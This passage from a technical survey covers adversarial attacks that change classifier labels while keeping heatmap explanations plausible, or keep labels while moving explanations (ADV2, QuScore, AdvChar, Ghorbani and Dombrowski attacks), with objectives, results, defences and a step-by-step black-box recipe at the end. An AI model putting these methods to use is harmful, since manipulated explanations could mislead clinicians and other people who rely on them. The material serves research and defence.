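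The heatmap an attacker needs also depends on the attack's target. An attacker who wants a reader to accept one chosen wrong class needs a map whose bright region is visible, meaningful and relevant to that class. If any wrong class will do, a less specific map is enough, such as one that highlights several regions or is nearly uniform, because it gives the reader nothing definite to object to.

### Who reads the explanation, and what they can do about it

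The framework distinguishes eight situations in which people deploy classifiers. Some depend on whether a person can intervene, and others on how much the reader knows. One system can be in several of these situations.

| Situation | Examples | Attacks that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| S1: nobody can correct the output in time | Self-driving cars, mass content filtering | Any change of label |
| S2: developers debug or validate the model | Any task | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
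| S3: the model's decision outranks the expert's | Credit risk, risk of reoffending | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S4: the reader has no expertise | Banking, malware classification | Any |
| S5: the reader has some expertise | Complex diagnosis, economic forecasts | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 |
| S6: the reader is an expert | Sentiment in text, pictures of several objects | A.1.1, A.3, using ambiguity |
| S7: the reader is an expert on some aspects only | Classes arranged in a hierarchy | Any that fits what the reader knows |
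| S8: the explanation matters more than the label | Machine maintenance, diagnosis, loans | A.1, A.2.1 |

In S8, for example, an engineer who is warned that a machine is about to fail also needs to know why, because the cause determines the repair. An attacker can do damage by leaving the warning in place and changing the explanation.

The scheme is weakest in its entries for the least and most knowledgeable readers. It defines an expert as someone who will notice a wrong label or explanation, which leaves the attacker only ambiguous cases. Because this is true by definition, it doesn't help much in predicting what a real specialist would do when tired. Under the framework, any attack on readers with no expertise should pass without suspicion. This is plausible, but a reader who can't judge an explanation may also ignore it, and then the attacker gains nothing by controlling it.

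### One skin lesion and several readers

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into melanoma (a dangerous cancer), ordinary mole, and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless waxy growth). The classifier displays a heatmap beside each label. One patient has a melanoma that is mostly an even brown, with a dark, irregular patch at one edge. Without an attack, the classifier labels the lesion melanoma, and the heatmap is brightest on the dark patch.

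The first reader is a general practitioner with some training in skin disease (situation S5). An attacker who cares only about the label changes it to "mole", and the heatmap happens to land on the healthy skin around the lesion. The doctor notices that something is wrong and refers the patient to a specialist. A joint attack produces the same label but puts the heatmap on the even brown area, which looks like a harmless mole (A.2.1). The doctor, who had half suspected cancer, is reassured and sends the patient home. A test that checks only the label would score the two attacks equally.

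If the heatmap instead highlights a rough-looking area that suggests a keratosis, the explanation and the label disagree (A.2.2), and the doctor may well notice. But moles and keratoses are both harmless, so noticing this may not help the patient. An inconsistency protects people only if it would lead the reader to act differently, which the four cases don't capture.

A heatmap on the dark patch beside the label "mole" (A.3) could also mislead the doctor, who may read it as evidence that the model examined the suspicious area and found it harmless. The same attack would work less well if the system gave written reasons, because "dark, irregular edge" obviously contradicts the label "mole".

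The attacker can also leave the label at "melanoma" and move the heatmap to the brown area (A.1.1). If the doctor takes a small tissue sample where the heatmap is brightest, the sample may miss the cancer and the laboratory may report that the lesion is harmless. A label-only test would count this attack as a complete failure because the label stayed correct. The case belongs to S8 because the doctor used the explanation to decide where to take the sample.

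The outcome also depends on who reads the output. A patient who uses the classifier through a phone app (S4) sees the word "mole" and a coloured picture, and cannot assess either. A dermatologist (S6) can see the dark patch without help, so the attacker would need a lesion that is ambiguous even to specialists. If software books appointments directly from the label (S1), nobody sees the heatmap, so the label-only attack does as much harm as the joint one.

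### Where nobody reads the explanation

The argument doesn't apply to the appointment software or to many similar uses. A filter that checks every upload to a video site, or a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second, acts on the label before anyone could read an explanation. A label-only threat model is adequate for those uses, at least as far as explanations are concerned.

Developers may still look at explanations when they test such a system or investigate a crash. An attacker could try to hide a fault from them, for instance by making a wrong label look like a reasonable response to an unclear picture. But that attack targets the developers, and it works over weeks of development rather than at the moment of the decision. Someone writing a threat model for the car would do better to treat it separately than to add an explanation test to every attack on the label.

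### Whether a stable label is enough

Suppose a defender has proved that no permitted perturbation can change the classifier's label. If the original label was right, A.2.1, A.2.2 and A.3 are impossible because each requires a wrong label, but A.1 is still possible.

A small variation on the toy classifier shows why. Let the margin of the correct class be

$$z = 4b - 2 + 0.01\sin(1000a)$$

and let $b$ be 1, so that the margin is about 2. The sine term adds tiny ripples that move the margin by at most 0.01 either way. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01, the margin never falls below 1.95, so the label can't change. But a gradient map displays slopes, and the slope in $a$ is $10\cos(1000a)$, which swings between −10 and 10. If $a$ starts at the top of a ripple, its slope is zero and the map shows $b$ as the only important feature. Moving $a$ by 0.0016 makes its slope 10 in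 absolute terms, against 4 for $b$, and the map now shows $a$ as much the more important of the two.

I chose this function to make the point, and an interpreter that averaged slopes over a wider area would smooth the ripples away. Still, it shows that proving that a label is stable doesn't prove that its explanation is.

A stable label can also be wrong. If the classifier mislabels the unaltered picture, an attacker can manipulate only the explanation, making an unconvincing error convincing. This is A.2.1 again, but it is possible even when no attack can change the classifier's labels. Such opportunities would not be rare with weak classifiers such as Marro and Lombardi's small CIFAR-10 networks, which often mislabelled ordinary pictures. However, the attacker has to wait for a suitable mistake and can't choose which wrong label appears.

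### Attackers with cheaper methods

Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about small perturbations also apply to attacks on explanations. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, and the phishing attackers NIST describes did not use optimisation. If real attackers seldom calculate a minimal perturbation, they may be even less likely to calculate one that also produces a chosen heatmap.

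This weakens the case for one kind of attack more than the case for considering explanations. An attacker who can submit any genuine-looking picture can take twenty photographs and send the one with the most convincing output, including the explanation. This requires no gradients, but the attacker must be able to see the system's explanations. Someone at the other end must also read the explanation, and a phishing detector or a copyright filter may have no such reader.

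Norms are also a poor proxy for what people notice. If a greyscale picture 224 pixels square consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white throughout. The L2 distance between the two pictures is 224, the largest possible at that size, yet a person would see the same stripes. Erasing a four-pixel decimal point from a scanned invoice produces an L2 distance of only 2, but can turn 1.50 into 150. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reader to regard two pictures as equivalent. Goodfellow's handwritten digits showed the same thing for L2.

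The usual limit on perturbations and the usual test of success are both proxies for a person's judgement. Adding the explanation to the test of success corrects only the test. A threat model could specify the explanation carefully and still allow perturbations that any reader would notice, or forbid ones that no reader would notice.

### Whether research ignores explanations

A stronger version of the argument is that research on adversarial examples has overlooked explanations. This is true of the main benchmarks, which score only the label and the size of the perturbation.

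Researchers in a separate line of work have studied attacks on explanations since about 2017, including attacks that change the heatmap but keep the label fixed and attacks that change both the label and the explanation. In their 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek call this area adversarial explainable AI, or AdvXAI, and cover more than 50 papers on attacks, defences and the related problem of manipulating fairness metrics. However, a defence can still reach the top of the best-known leaderboard without anyone testing its explanations.

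Explanations can also help an attacker directly. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model or infer private data. A supposedly black-box service that returns exact gradient maps also reveals information that many white-box attacks start from. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker sees the explanation.

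One practical reason the benchmarks leave out explanations is that test pictures come with correct labels but not correct explanations. More than one explanation can also be correct, as with the L1 and L-infinity counterfactuals for the same refused loan, which gave different advice but were both true. The framework compares an explanation with the one a person would give, but people differ, and a heatmap that no person would have drawn may still describe the model accurately. For example, if a network recognises pandas by their bamboo, a heatmap that highlights the bamboo is accurate.

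If an attack leaves the label unchanged, a benchmark can at least use the original explanation as a reference, because a tiny change to the picture shouldn't greatly change the reasons for the same label. That reference no longer works when the attack changes the label, for example from "panda" to "gibbon". Accurate explanations of the two labels ought to differ, so a large difference could mean either that the attacker has tampered with the explanation or that the interpreter is working properly.

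Even with a reference, the benchmark needs a way to compare two maps, and a norm has the same weakness for maps as for pictures. Suppose the bright part of a heatmap is a 20-by-20-pixel square on the panda's face and the rest is zero. Moving the square 20 pixels to another part of the face changes the map by an L2 distance of about 28, and so does moving it 150 pixels onto the bamboo, because in both cases 400 pixels go dark and another 400 light up. Only the move onto the bamboo would give a reader a reason to doubt the label.

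## Changing the label while keeping the explanation

An attacker who wants both a wrong label and a convincing heatmap has to build the heatmap into the objective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, did this with an attack called ADV2. They begin with a minimum-norm problem that has two conditions:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{and} \quad g(f, x+\delta) = m_t$$

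Here $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and $m_t$ is the attribution map the attacker wants displayed with it. This is the joint problem from the previous section, but with only one acceptable explanation instead of a set. To keep the explanation unchanged, the attacker sets $m_t$ to the map of the unaltered picture.

### What the explanation costs in the toy case

Attacking an interpreter first requires choosing one for the toy classifier. A common attribution method multiplies each feature by its gradient, which here gives $3a$ and $4b$. At the original input the attributions are 3 and 4, so the first feature has 43% of the total. When the label flips, both attributions change sign and the shares stay comparable.

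The table gives the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a wrong label and a given share for the first feature, with both features kept between 0 and 1.

| Attacker's aim | a | b | First feature's share | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label only | 0.76 | 0.68 | 46% | 0.400 |
| Wrong label, original shares | 0.714 | 0.714 | 43% | 0.404 |
| Wrong label, 60% on the first feature | 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.500 |
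| Wrong label, 80% on the first feature | 1 | 0.19 | 80% | 0.813 |

Keeping the original explanation makes the perturbation only 1% larger, while requiring an explanation that puts 80% on the first feature doubles it. Under L-infinity, keeping the original explanation does not make the perturbation any larger, because the smallest perturbation already lowers both features by the same amount.

The choice of interpreter matters even more. A plain gradient map shows the slopes, 3 and 4, which are the same for every input in a linear model. Every attack on the label therefore leaves this map unchanged, including attacks that make no attempt to preserve the explanation.

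### What the solvable version gives up

For a deep network, both conditions are too non-linear to enforce directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the size of the perturbation and minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell_{\text{prd}}(f(x+\delta), t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}(g(f, x+\delta), m_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. The explanation loss is the squared L2 distance between the displayed map and the target map, weighted by $\lambda$. PGD searches for the lowest total loss within the budget.

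This version no longer looks for the smallest perturbation. As with any fixed-budget attack, a success shows only that a suitable perturbation within $\epsilon$ exists. It doesn't show how much larger the perturbation must be to keep the explanation as well as change the label, which was 1% in the toy case. A defender who knows the label-only minimum could use that figure to work out the minimum for a joint attack.

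The two conditions are also no longer strict requirements, because the search can trade one against the other. Suppose the toy attacker has an L2 budget of 0.402, which is slightly more than it needs to change the label but slightly less than it needs to change the label and keep the original shares. With a small $\lambda$, the label changes and the first feature's share moves to 46%. With a very large $\lambda$, that share stays at 43% and the margin falls only to 0.01, so the label is still correct. The search returns a perturbation in both cases, so somebody has to check afterwards whether the label changed and decide how similar two maps must be to count as the same.

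After the label has changed, the prediction loss also keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. The attack can therefore use part of its perturbation budget to increase that confidence, when the attacker might have preferred an explanation map closer to the original.

### The test on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV2 on two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each with 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it had classified correctly. For every picture, they chose a wrong class at random as the target class and used the original picture's map as the target map. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255. They assumed the attacker had full access to the classifier and the interpreter, reasoning that an attacker without it could train a substitute classifier and derive an interpreter from that.

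They attacked four interpreters that work in different ways:

- GRAD is the gradient map.
- CAM is the class activation map.
- MASK searches for a small part of the picture that, when replaced with noise, sharply lowers the probability of the class.
- RTS is a separate network, trained to predict in one pass which part of a picture the classifier needs.

The table shows how often the label changed to the chosen class, and how much the map changed on ResNet-50. Map change is the average absolute difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

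| Interpreter | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, DenseNet-169 | Map change, ordinary PGD | Map change, ADV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Average confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98 throughout, so attacking the explanation barely reduced success or confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested Grad-CAM separately and got a similar result. Every label changed, and the map moved by 0.07 instead of 0.22.

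They also measured how much the bright areas of two maps overlap, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area bright in both maps divided by the area bright in at least one. On ResNet-50, ADV2 raised the overlap with the original map from 0.21 to 0.65 for MASK and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS. GRAD had the lowest overlap of the four, but it was still above 0.5, the usual threshold for a match in object detection.

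An overlap of 0.5 is a lenient standard. If both bright areas are the same size, a third of the original area can go dark without the score falling below 0.5. At 0.65, about a fifth can. In a picture of a skin lesion, that fifth could cover the dark patch that worries a doctor.

The results also don't show how often the attack changed the label while keeping the map similar. The success rate covers only the label, and the map scores are averages over pictures. Even with a 100% success rate and an average overlap of 0.65, the map could have changed noticeably on a sizeable minority of pictures.

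Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on a competition-winning classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven diseases with about 82% accuracy. The average overlap was above 0.62 for all four interpreters. They also tried a version of the attack that shifts pixels slightly to new positions instead of altering their brightness. The maps again stayed much closer to the originals than under an ordinary attack of that kind, although this version worked less well against MASK than against the other interpreters.

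### What a reader makes of an unchanged heatmap

All these scores compare the displayed map with the map of the original picture. An investigator who has both pictures could make that comparison, but the person using the system usually sees only the altered one. They can only judge whether the heatmap makes sense for that picture and its label.

By that test, the original map isn't always the attacker's best choice. It fits the true class, so it may clash with the wrong label (case A.3 from the previous section). If the heatmap highlights a panda's face and the label is "fire engine", the heatmap won't make the label believable. Random target classes produce many such errors on ImageNet. Most of the other 999 classes look nothing like the picture, so anyone can see the mistake without an explanation.

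The skin-lesion test is more relevant because many people can't judge a lesion themselves. Even there, keeping the map unchanged could help or hurt the attacker. A highlighted dark patch beside the label "mole" could reassure a doctor, as in the earlier example, but it could also lead the doctor to look more closely and order a biopsy.

The objective does not restrict the attacker to the original map. Setting $m_t$ to a harmless-looking part of the lesion would give an explanation that supports the wrong label. But there is little evidence that people would accept either version. Zhang and colleagues call the maps "perceptually indistinguishable" from the originals based on their own comparison of samples, not on a test of readers who have to make a decision.

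### Why one picture can satisfy both conditions

The attack changes the label while keeping the heatmap, although a completely different label ought to come with a different heatmap if heatmaps show what the classifier relied on. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that the interpreter describes only part of the classifier's behaviour, so an attacker can manipulate the classifier and the interpreter separately.

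They tested this by using target explanations unrelated to the picture. In one experiment, the target map was a rectangle or circle of random size, angle and position, bright inside and dark outside, and the target class was also random. On ResNet-50, the label changed to the target class in 99% to 100% of cases, with confidence of at least 0.95. The next table shows how far the resulting maps were from the target and original maps.

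| Interpreter | Distance from the random target | Distance from the original map |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The attacker had nearly complete control over the CAM and RTS maps but much less over the GRAD maps, which ended up not much closer to the target than to the original. Zhang and colleagues' claim that an attacker can choose the explanation arbitrarily is therefore too strong for gradient maps.

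In another experiment, they took the target map from a picture of a third class. For example, a panda photograph might get the label "gibbon" and the heatmap of a teapot. Every attack changed the label as intended, with confidence of at least 0.99, and the resulting maps closely resembled the target maps.

These experiments show that the label and the heatmap can vary independently, but they don't quite show that the heatmaps were wrong. An attack that makes the classifier output "gibbon" while the heatmap highlights a rectangle in the corner may have put the evidence for "gibbon" in that rectangle. The classifier would then be relying on the corner, and the heatmap would be accurate. One test would be to replace the rectangle with noise. If the classifier still output "gibbon", the heatmap was wrong.

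The toy classifier also shows that a joint attack doesn't need a faulty interpreter. In a linear model, feature times gradient is exactly what each feature contributes to the score, so the gap Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't exist. The attack still changed the label and kept the shares, because shares leave out the total. A heatmap leaves out much more. If a panda or a gibbon is in the middle of a picture, a faithful heatmap could show a bright spot there for either one. Some of ADV2's success probably comes from how little information any heatmap contains, which a more faithful interpreter wouldn't fix.

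Zhang and colleagues do find one real conflict between the two aims. Integrated gradients, a relative of the gradient map, adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a black picture, to the actual picture. Its attributions always sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two. If an attack raises the probability of the wrong class from 1% to 99%, the attributions for that class must therefore change by at least 0.98 in total:

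$$\lVert m_{\text{altered}} - m_{\text{original}} \rVert_1 \ \ge\ f(x+\delta) - f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the wrong class. A more confident error forces a larger change in the map, so an attacker has to trade confidence against preserving the explanation as well as against keeping the perturbation small. The same constraint applies to the toy attributions, which sum to 7 at the original input and must sum to 5 at the boundary, so they have to change by at least 2 in total.

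But this bound protects a reader only if the display preserves it. The attack that keeps the shares lowers the toy attributions from 3 and 4 to 2.14 and 2.86. Software that rescales every map to make its largest value fully bright would display the same picture before and after the attack. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack.

### Using several interpreters

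If each interpreter captures a different aspect of the classifier, an adversarial example that works against one may not work against another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by building adversarial examples against one interpreter and computing their maps with the others. The figures are again average changes from the original map, so a low number means that the attack also worked against the other interpreter.

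| Map drawn by | Attack on GRAD | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

On an interpreter that the attacker hadn't targeted, the maps usually changed about as much as under ordinary PGD. Attacks built against MASK changed the RTS maps so much that they were easy to detect. Attacks built against CAM partly transferred, reducing the change relative to PGD by about a third on MASK and about two fifths on RTS.

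This suggests showing the output of several interpreters and treating disagreement as a warning. Zhang and colleagues propose the idea without testing it, and name two difficulties. Interpreters often disagree about ordinary pictures, so a defender needs some way to tell suspicious disagreement from the usual kind. An attacker who knows which interpreters are in use can also add an explanation loss for each:

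$$\ell_{\text{prd}} + \lambda_1 \ell_{\text{int},1} + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{int},2} + \dots$$

Each added interpreter can only raise the true minimum perturbation or leave it unchanged, since the attacker has one more condition to meet. The size of any increase has to be measured experimentally. The poor transfer in the table doesn't measure it, because those attacks weren't designed to fool more than one interpreter. In the toy case, a second interpreter doesn't raise the minimum, because the attack that keeps the shares also leaves the gradient map unchanged.

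### Training the interpreter against the attack

Zhang and colleagues did try a second defence, which they call adversarial interpretation distillation, or AID. It generates ADV2 examples while the interpreter is being trained and adds a term to the training loss:

$$-\lVert g(x) - g(A(x)) \rVert_1$$

where $A(x)$ is the attacked version of picture $x$. Minimising this pushes the two maps apart. Adversarial training of a classifier does the opposite, since it teaches the classifier to give the same answer for both pictures. Here the label has changed, so the interpreter should react.

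They compared an ordinary RTS interpreter with one trained in this way. On pictures that random noise had caused ResNet to misclassify, the retrained interpreter's maps changed much more than the ordinary one's. When they ran ADV2, the ordinary interpreter's map stayed nearly the same as the original, while the retrained one's was clearly different. On unaltered pictures, the two interpreters behaved almost identically.

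This result is encouraging, but it covers only one interpreter, RTS, which is also the only one of the four in the study with its own training to change. GRAD and CAM compute their explanations from the classifier with fixed formulas, and MASK runs a new search for each picture, so protecting them would mean retraining the classifier. As with defensive distillation, the attack may also have failed only because its search became harder, which a stronger attack could reveal.

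The defence also relies on somebody noticing that something is wrong. The label is still incorrect, and the retrained interpreter only produces a heatmap that looks different from one the reader has never seen. A heatmap that also looked wrong for the label would help more, but the training term doesn't require this.

### Later attacks on images

In *AdvEdge*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues refined ADV2 by concentrating the perturbation on image edges within the regions that the heatmap highlights. Noise is harder to see along an edge than on a smooth surface. They report smaller visible changes than ADV2 and heatmaps closer to the originals.

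Abdukhamidov and colleagues also re-ran ADV2, using the original code on about 10,000 pictures from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes. The attack again changed the label every time, but average confidence in the wrong class was between 53% and 92%, depending on the network and interpreter, compared with at least 98% in the original experiment. For CAM on ResNet-50, it fell from about 100% to 57%. The researchers attribute the difference to the data and models. The networks had the same architectures in both studies, so this isn't a full explanation, and a shorter search may have contributed. The finding that a joint attack changes the label has held up better than the finding that it does so without reducing confidence.

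A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most pictures an attacker adds it to. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained a network to generate such patterns while keeping the heatmaps unchanged. They describe the two goals as contradictory because the perturbation tends to become the most influential part of the picture, which is what a heatmap is meant to find. Their objective stops rewarding progress on the label once the label loss reaches a threshold, much as Carlini and Wagner's kappa does. After that, the search concentrates on keeping the heatmap unchanged.

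On ImageNet pictures and a DenseNet-121 classifier, the joint patterns changed 76% to 78% of labels, about the same as two ordinary universal attacks. The overlap with the original maps improved, but not by much:

| Interpreter | Ordinary universal attacks | Joint universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 and 0.46 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| RTS | 0.68 and 0.60 | 0.72 and 0.74 |

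The clearest gain was for RTS on children's chest X-rays, where the overlap rose from about 0.72 to as much as 0.85. Ning and colleagues also built perturbations for individual pictures and compared them with ordinary PGD, using Grad-CAM. Both attacks changed every label, and the overlap on ResNet-18 was 0.65 for their attack and 0.55 for PGD.

The larger argument about threat models assumes that an attack on the label alone often produces an explanation that reveals the attack. Zhang and colleagues' baseline overlaps of 0.21 for MASK and 0.29 for RTS support that assumption. But in Ning and colleagues' results, several attacks that ignore the explanation still exceed 0.5. How often the explanation reveals an ordinary attack therefore depends heavily on the interpreter, the classifier and the kind of attack. These results also cast more doubt on 0.5 as a sign that a joint attack has succeeded,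 since an attack can reach it without being designed to preserve the explanation.

### Attacks without access to the system

ADV2 needs the gradients of both the classifier and the interpreter. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) introduces QuScore, an attack that removes this requirement and works without the attacker seeing the target's interpreter. The attacker builds five joint adversarial examples on their own model, then submits them to the target system and reads the probabilities it returns. If none of the five works, a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines two of them, makes small random changes and tries the result.

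QuScore changed the label in 95% to 100% of cases on ImageNet and two CIFAR datasets, and the median overlap with the original maps was above 0.8. On ImageNet it took between 158 and 480 queries on average, depending on the models, but the median was 5, so in at least half the cases one of the starting examples already worked. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from transfer between classifiers, and the maps also seem to stay close to the originals after transfer, provided the target uses the same type of interpreter. This fits the earlier table, where changing the type of interpreter exposed the attack.

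The main weakness is low confidence, which averaged between 0.41 and 0.58. Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge that the search stops as soon as the label is wrong. A user who sees "gibbon, 45%" may be suspicious whatever the heatmap looks like. The low confidence may also have made the heatmaps easier to preserve. QuScore got its highest overlaps on gradient maps, which were the hardest for ADV2, and the bound for integrated gradients implies that a less confident error requires less change in the map. The two studies calculated overlap differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

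*Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper by the same group, reports success rates of 99% and 100% on two networks with CAM. Its average query counts, 209.76 and 188.53, are identical to those in the longer paper, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

### Transformers and text

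Most of these experiments used convolutional networks designed in the mid-2010s. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to attacks on vision transformers coupled with interpreters. These models divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another, so some of their heatmaps come from a different mechanism than CAM's.

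In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) attack text classifiers by altering individual characters in the words that matter most to the classifier, while keeping the explanation close to the original. They tested seven language models and three interpreters, and substantially reduced accuracy by changing an average of two characters per text. Explanations of text classifiers typically highlight words, so they may draw the reader's attention to a word the attacker has misspelt. In that case, the attack depends on the reader taking the change for an ordinary typing error.

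## Changing the explanation while keeping the label

ADV2 changes the label and keeps the heatmap. The reverse attack keeps the label and changes the heatmap, so a correct label comes with a wrong reason, as when a doctor takes a tissue sample from the wrong part of a lesion. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(g(f,x),\ g(f,x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

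Here $D$ measures how far the explanation has moved. An attacker who wants a particular explanation minimises the distance to it instead.

The last condition requires the label to stay the same, whereas a minimum-norm attack requires it to change. If an attack keeps the label on every picture, its robustness-perturbation curve stays flat at the clean accuracy and its Attack Optimality Index is 0, even if it changes every heatmap.

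These attacks alter only the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes a different attack, in which whoever builds or supplies the system can retrain the model to give the same labels with different explanations.

### Moving the important pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet pictures that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. The methods were gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference picture and passes the differences back to the pixels.

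The attack uses one of three versions of $D$. One lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third raises the importance of a region the attacker has chosen. The search works like PGD. It takes 300 small steps and returns the image with the largest change in explanation among those that keep the original label.

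ReLU networks pose an obstacle to this search, because the gradient map is constant within each of their linear regions and gives the attacker no slope to follow. The attacker therefore searches on a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of the same function:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ makes softplus nearly identical to ReLU. The attacker then tests the finished picture on the original network.

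With a budget of 8 brightness levels, random noise alone disturbed the maps so much that, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The first two attacks reduced the overlap much further, without changing any labels or significantly changing the confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

Overlap can exaggerate the effect of noise, because the brightest dots in a speckled gradient map can change places without making the map look different. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, and that the shift in the centre of mass matched visible change better than overlap did. The attack on a chosen region gives clearer evidence that a reader could be misled. In one example, the network labelled a picture a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the attack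 moved all three maps to a cloud above the truck. There are no average results for this attack because each picture needs its own target region.

They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training pictures that affected it most. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, a one-step attack with the same budget left, on average, only two of the original five most influential training pictures in the top five. For one sunflower picture, the most influential training pictures changed from other sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that it showed a sunflower.

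### Reaching a chosen heatmap

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, aimed at a complete target map $m$. They minimised

$$\lVert g(f,x+\delta) - m \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the list of class probabilities and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. That term keeps every probability close to its original value, so the confidence figure doesn't give the attack away either.

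They attacked six attribution methods, including gradient maps, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides each unit's score among the units that fed it. For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet pictures so that the maps produced for the network VGG-16 would match those of other, randomly chosen pictures. For example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, no label changed, and the median change in the output probabilities was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

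ADV2 had much less control over gradient maps. Its task was harder because it also had to produce a confident wrong label and keep its perturbation within a fixed limit. Dombrowski and colleagues' objective has no such limit, although the altered pictures stayed very similar to the originals.

### How the map turns while the score stays still

A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. For a linear model, $H$ is zero, so the gradient map can't change. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the effect grows with the number of pixels, and illustrate this with a model that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a curved function, $q(w^\top x)$. But the gradient of this model is a multiple of $w$, so a perturbation scales every importance score by the same factor. Their measurements divide each score by the total,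 which removes that factor, so the illustration doesn't account for the changes they measured.

Dombrowski and colleagues consider only the direction of the gradient. All the pictures with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each picture is perpendicular to it. An attacker can therefore move a picture along the surface without changing its score, while the gradient changes direction as the surface curves.

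The rippled classifier from earlier, $z = 4b - 2 + 0.01\sin(1000a)$, shows how quickly this can happen. Raising $a$ by 0.0016 from the bottom of a ripple increases the score's slope along $a$ from 0 to 10, while the slope along $b$ stays at 4. It also adds 0.01 to the score, and lowering $b$ by 0.0025 cancels that increase exactly. At the starting point, the surface of constant score bends as sharply as a circle with a radius of 0.0004.

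For networks with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby pictures $x$ and $x'$ with the same score,

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x,x') \le \beta\, C\, d(x,x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the area, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On a strongly curved surface, $d$ can be much longer than the straight-line distance between two pictures, so almost identical pictures can have very different maps. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. A small $\beta$ rounds the kinks, which tightens the limit.

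The theorem shows that low curvature limits how much a gradient map can change, but not that high curvature always allows a large change. In the rippled example, the theorem's limit is about 7.6, but the actual change is 1.1, and two directions of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The experiments are better evidence for the curvature account. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$ in the network used to compute the explanation, the manipulated maps returned to roughly their original form. This also worked for LRP and the other methods that the theorem doesn't cover.

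### An attack without gradients

Both attacks so far need full access to the network. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need only its predictions and explanations:

1. Submit the original picture and note the class with the second-highest probability.
2. From a collection of pictures of that class, choose the one the model classifies with the most confidence.
3. Obtain the explanation for the chosen picture and select its most important pixel values.
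4. Blend those values into the original picture at the same positions, with a small weight.

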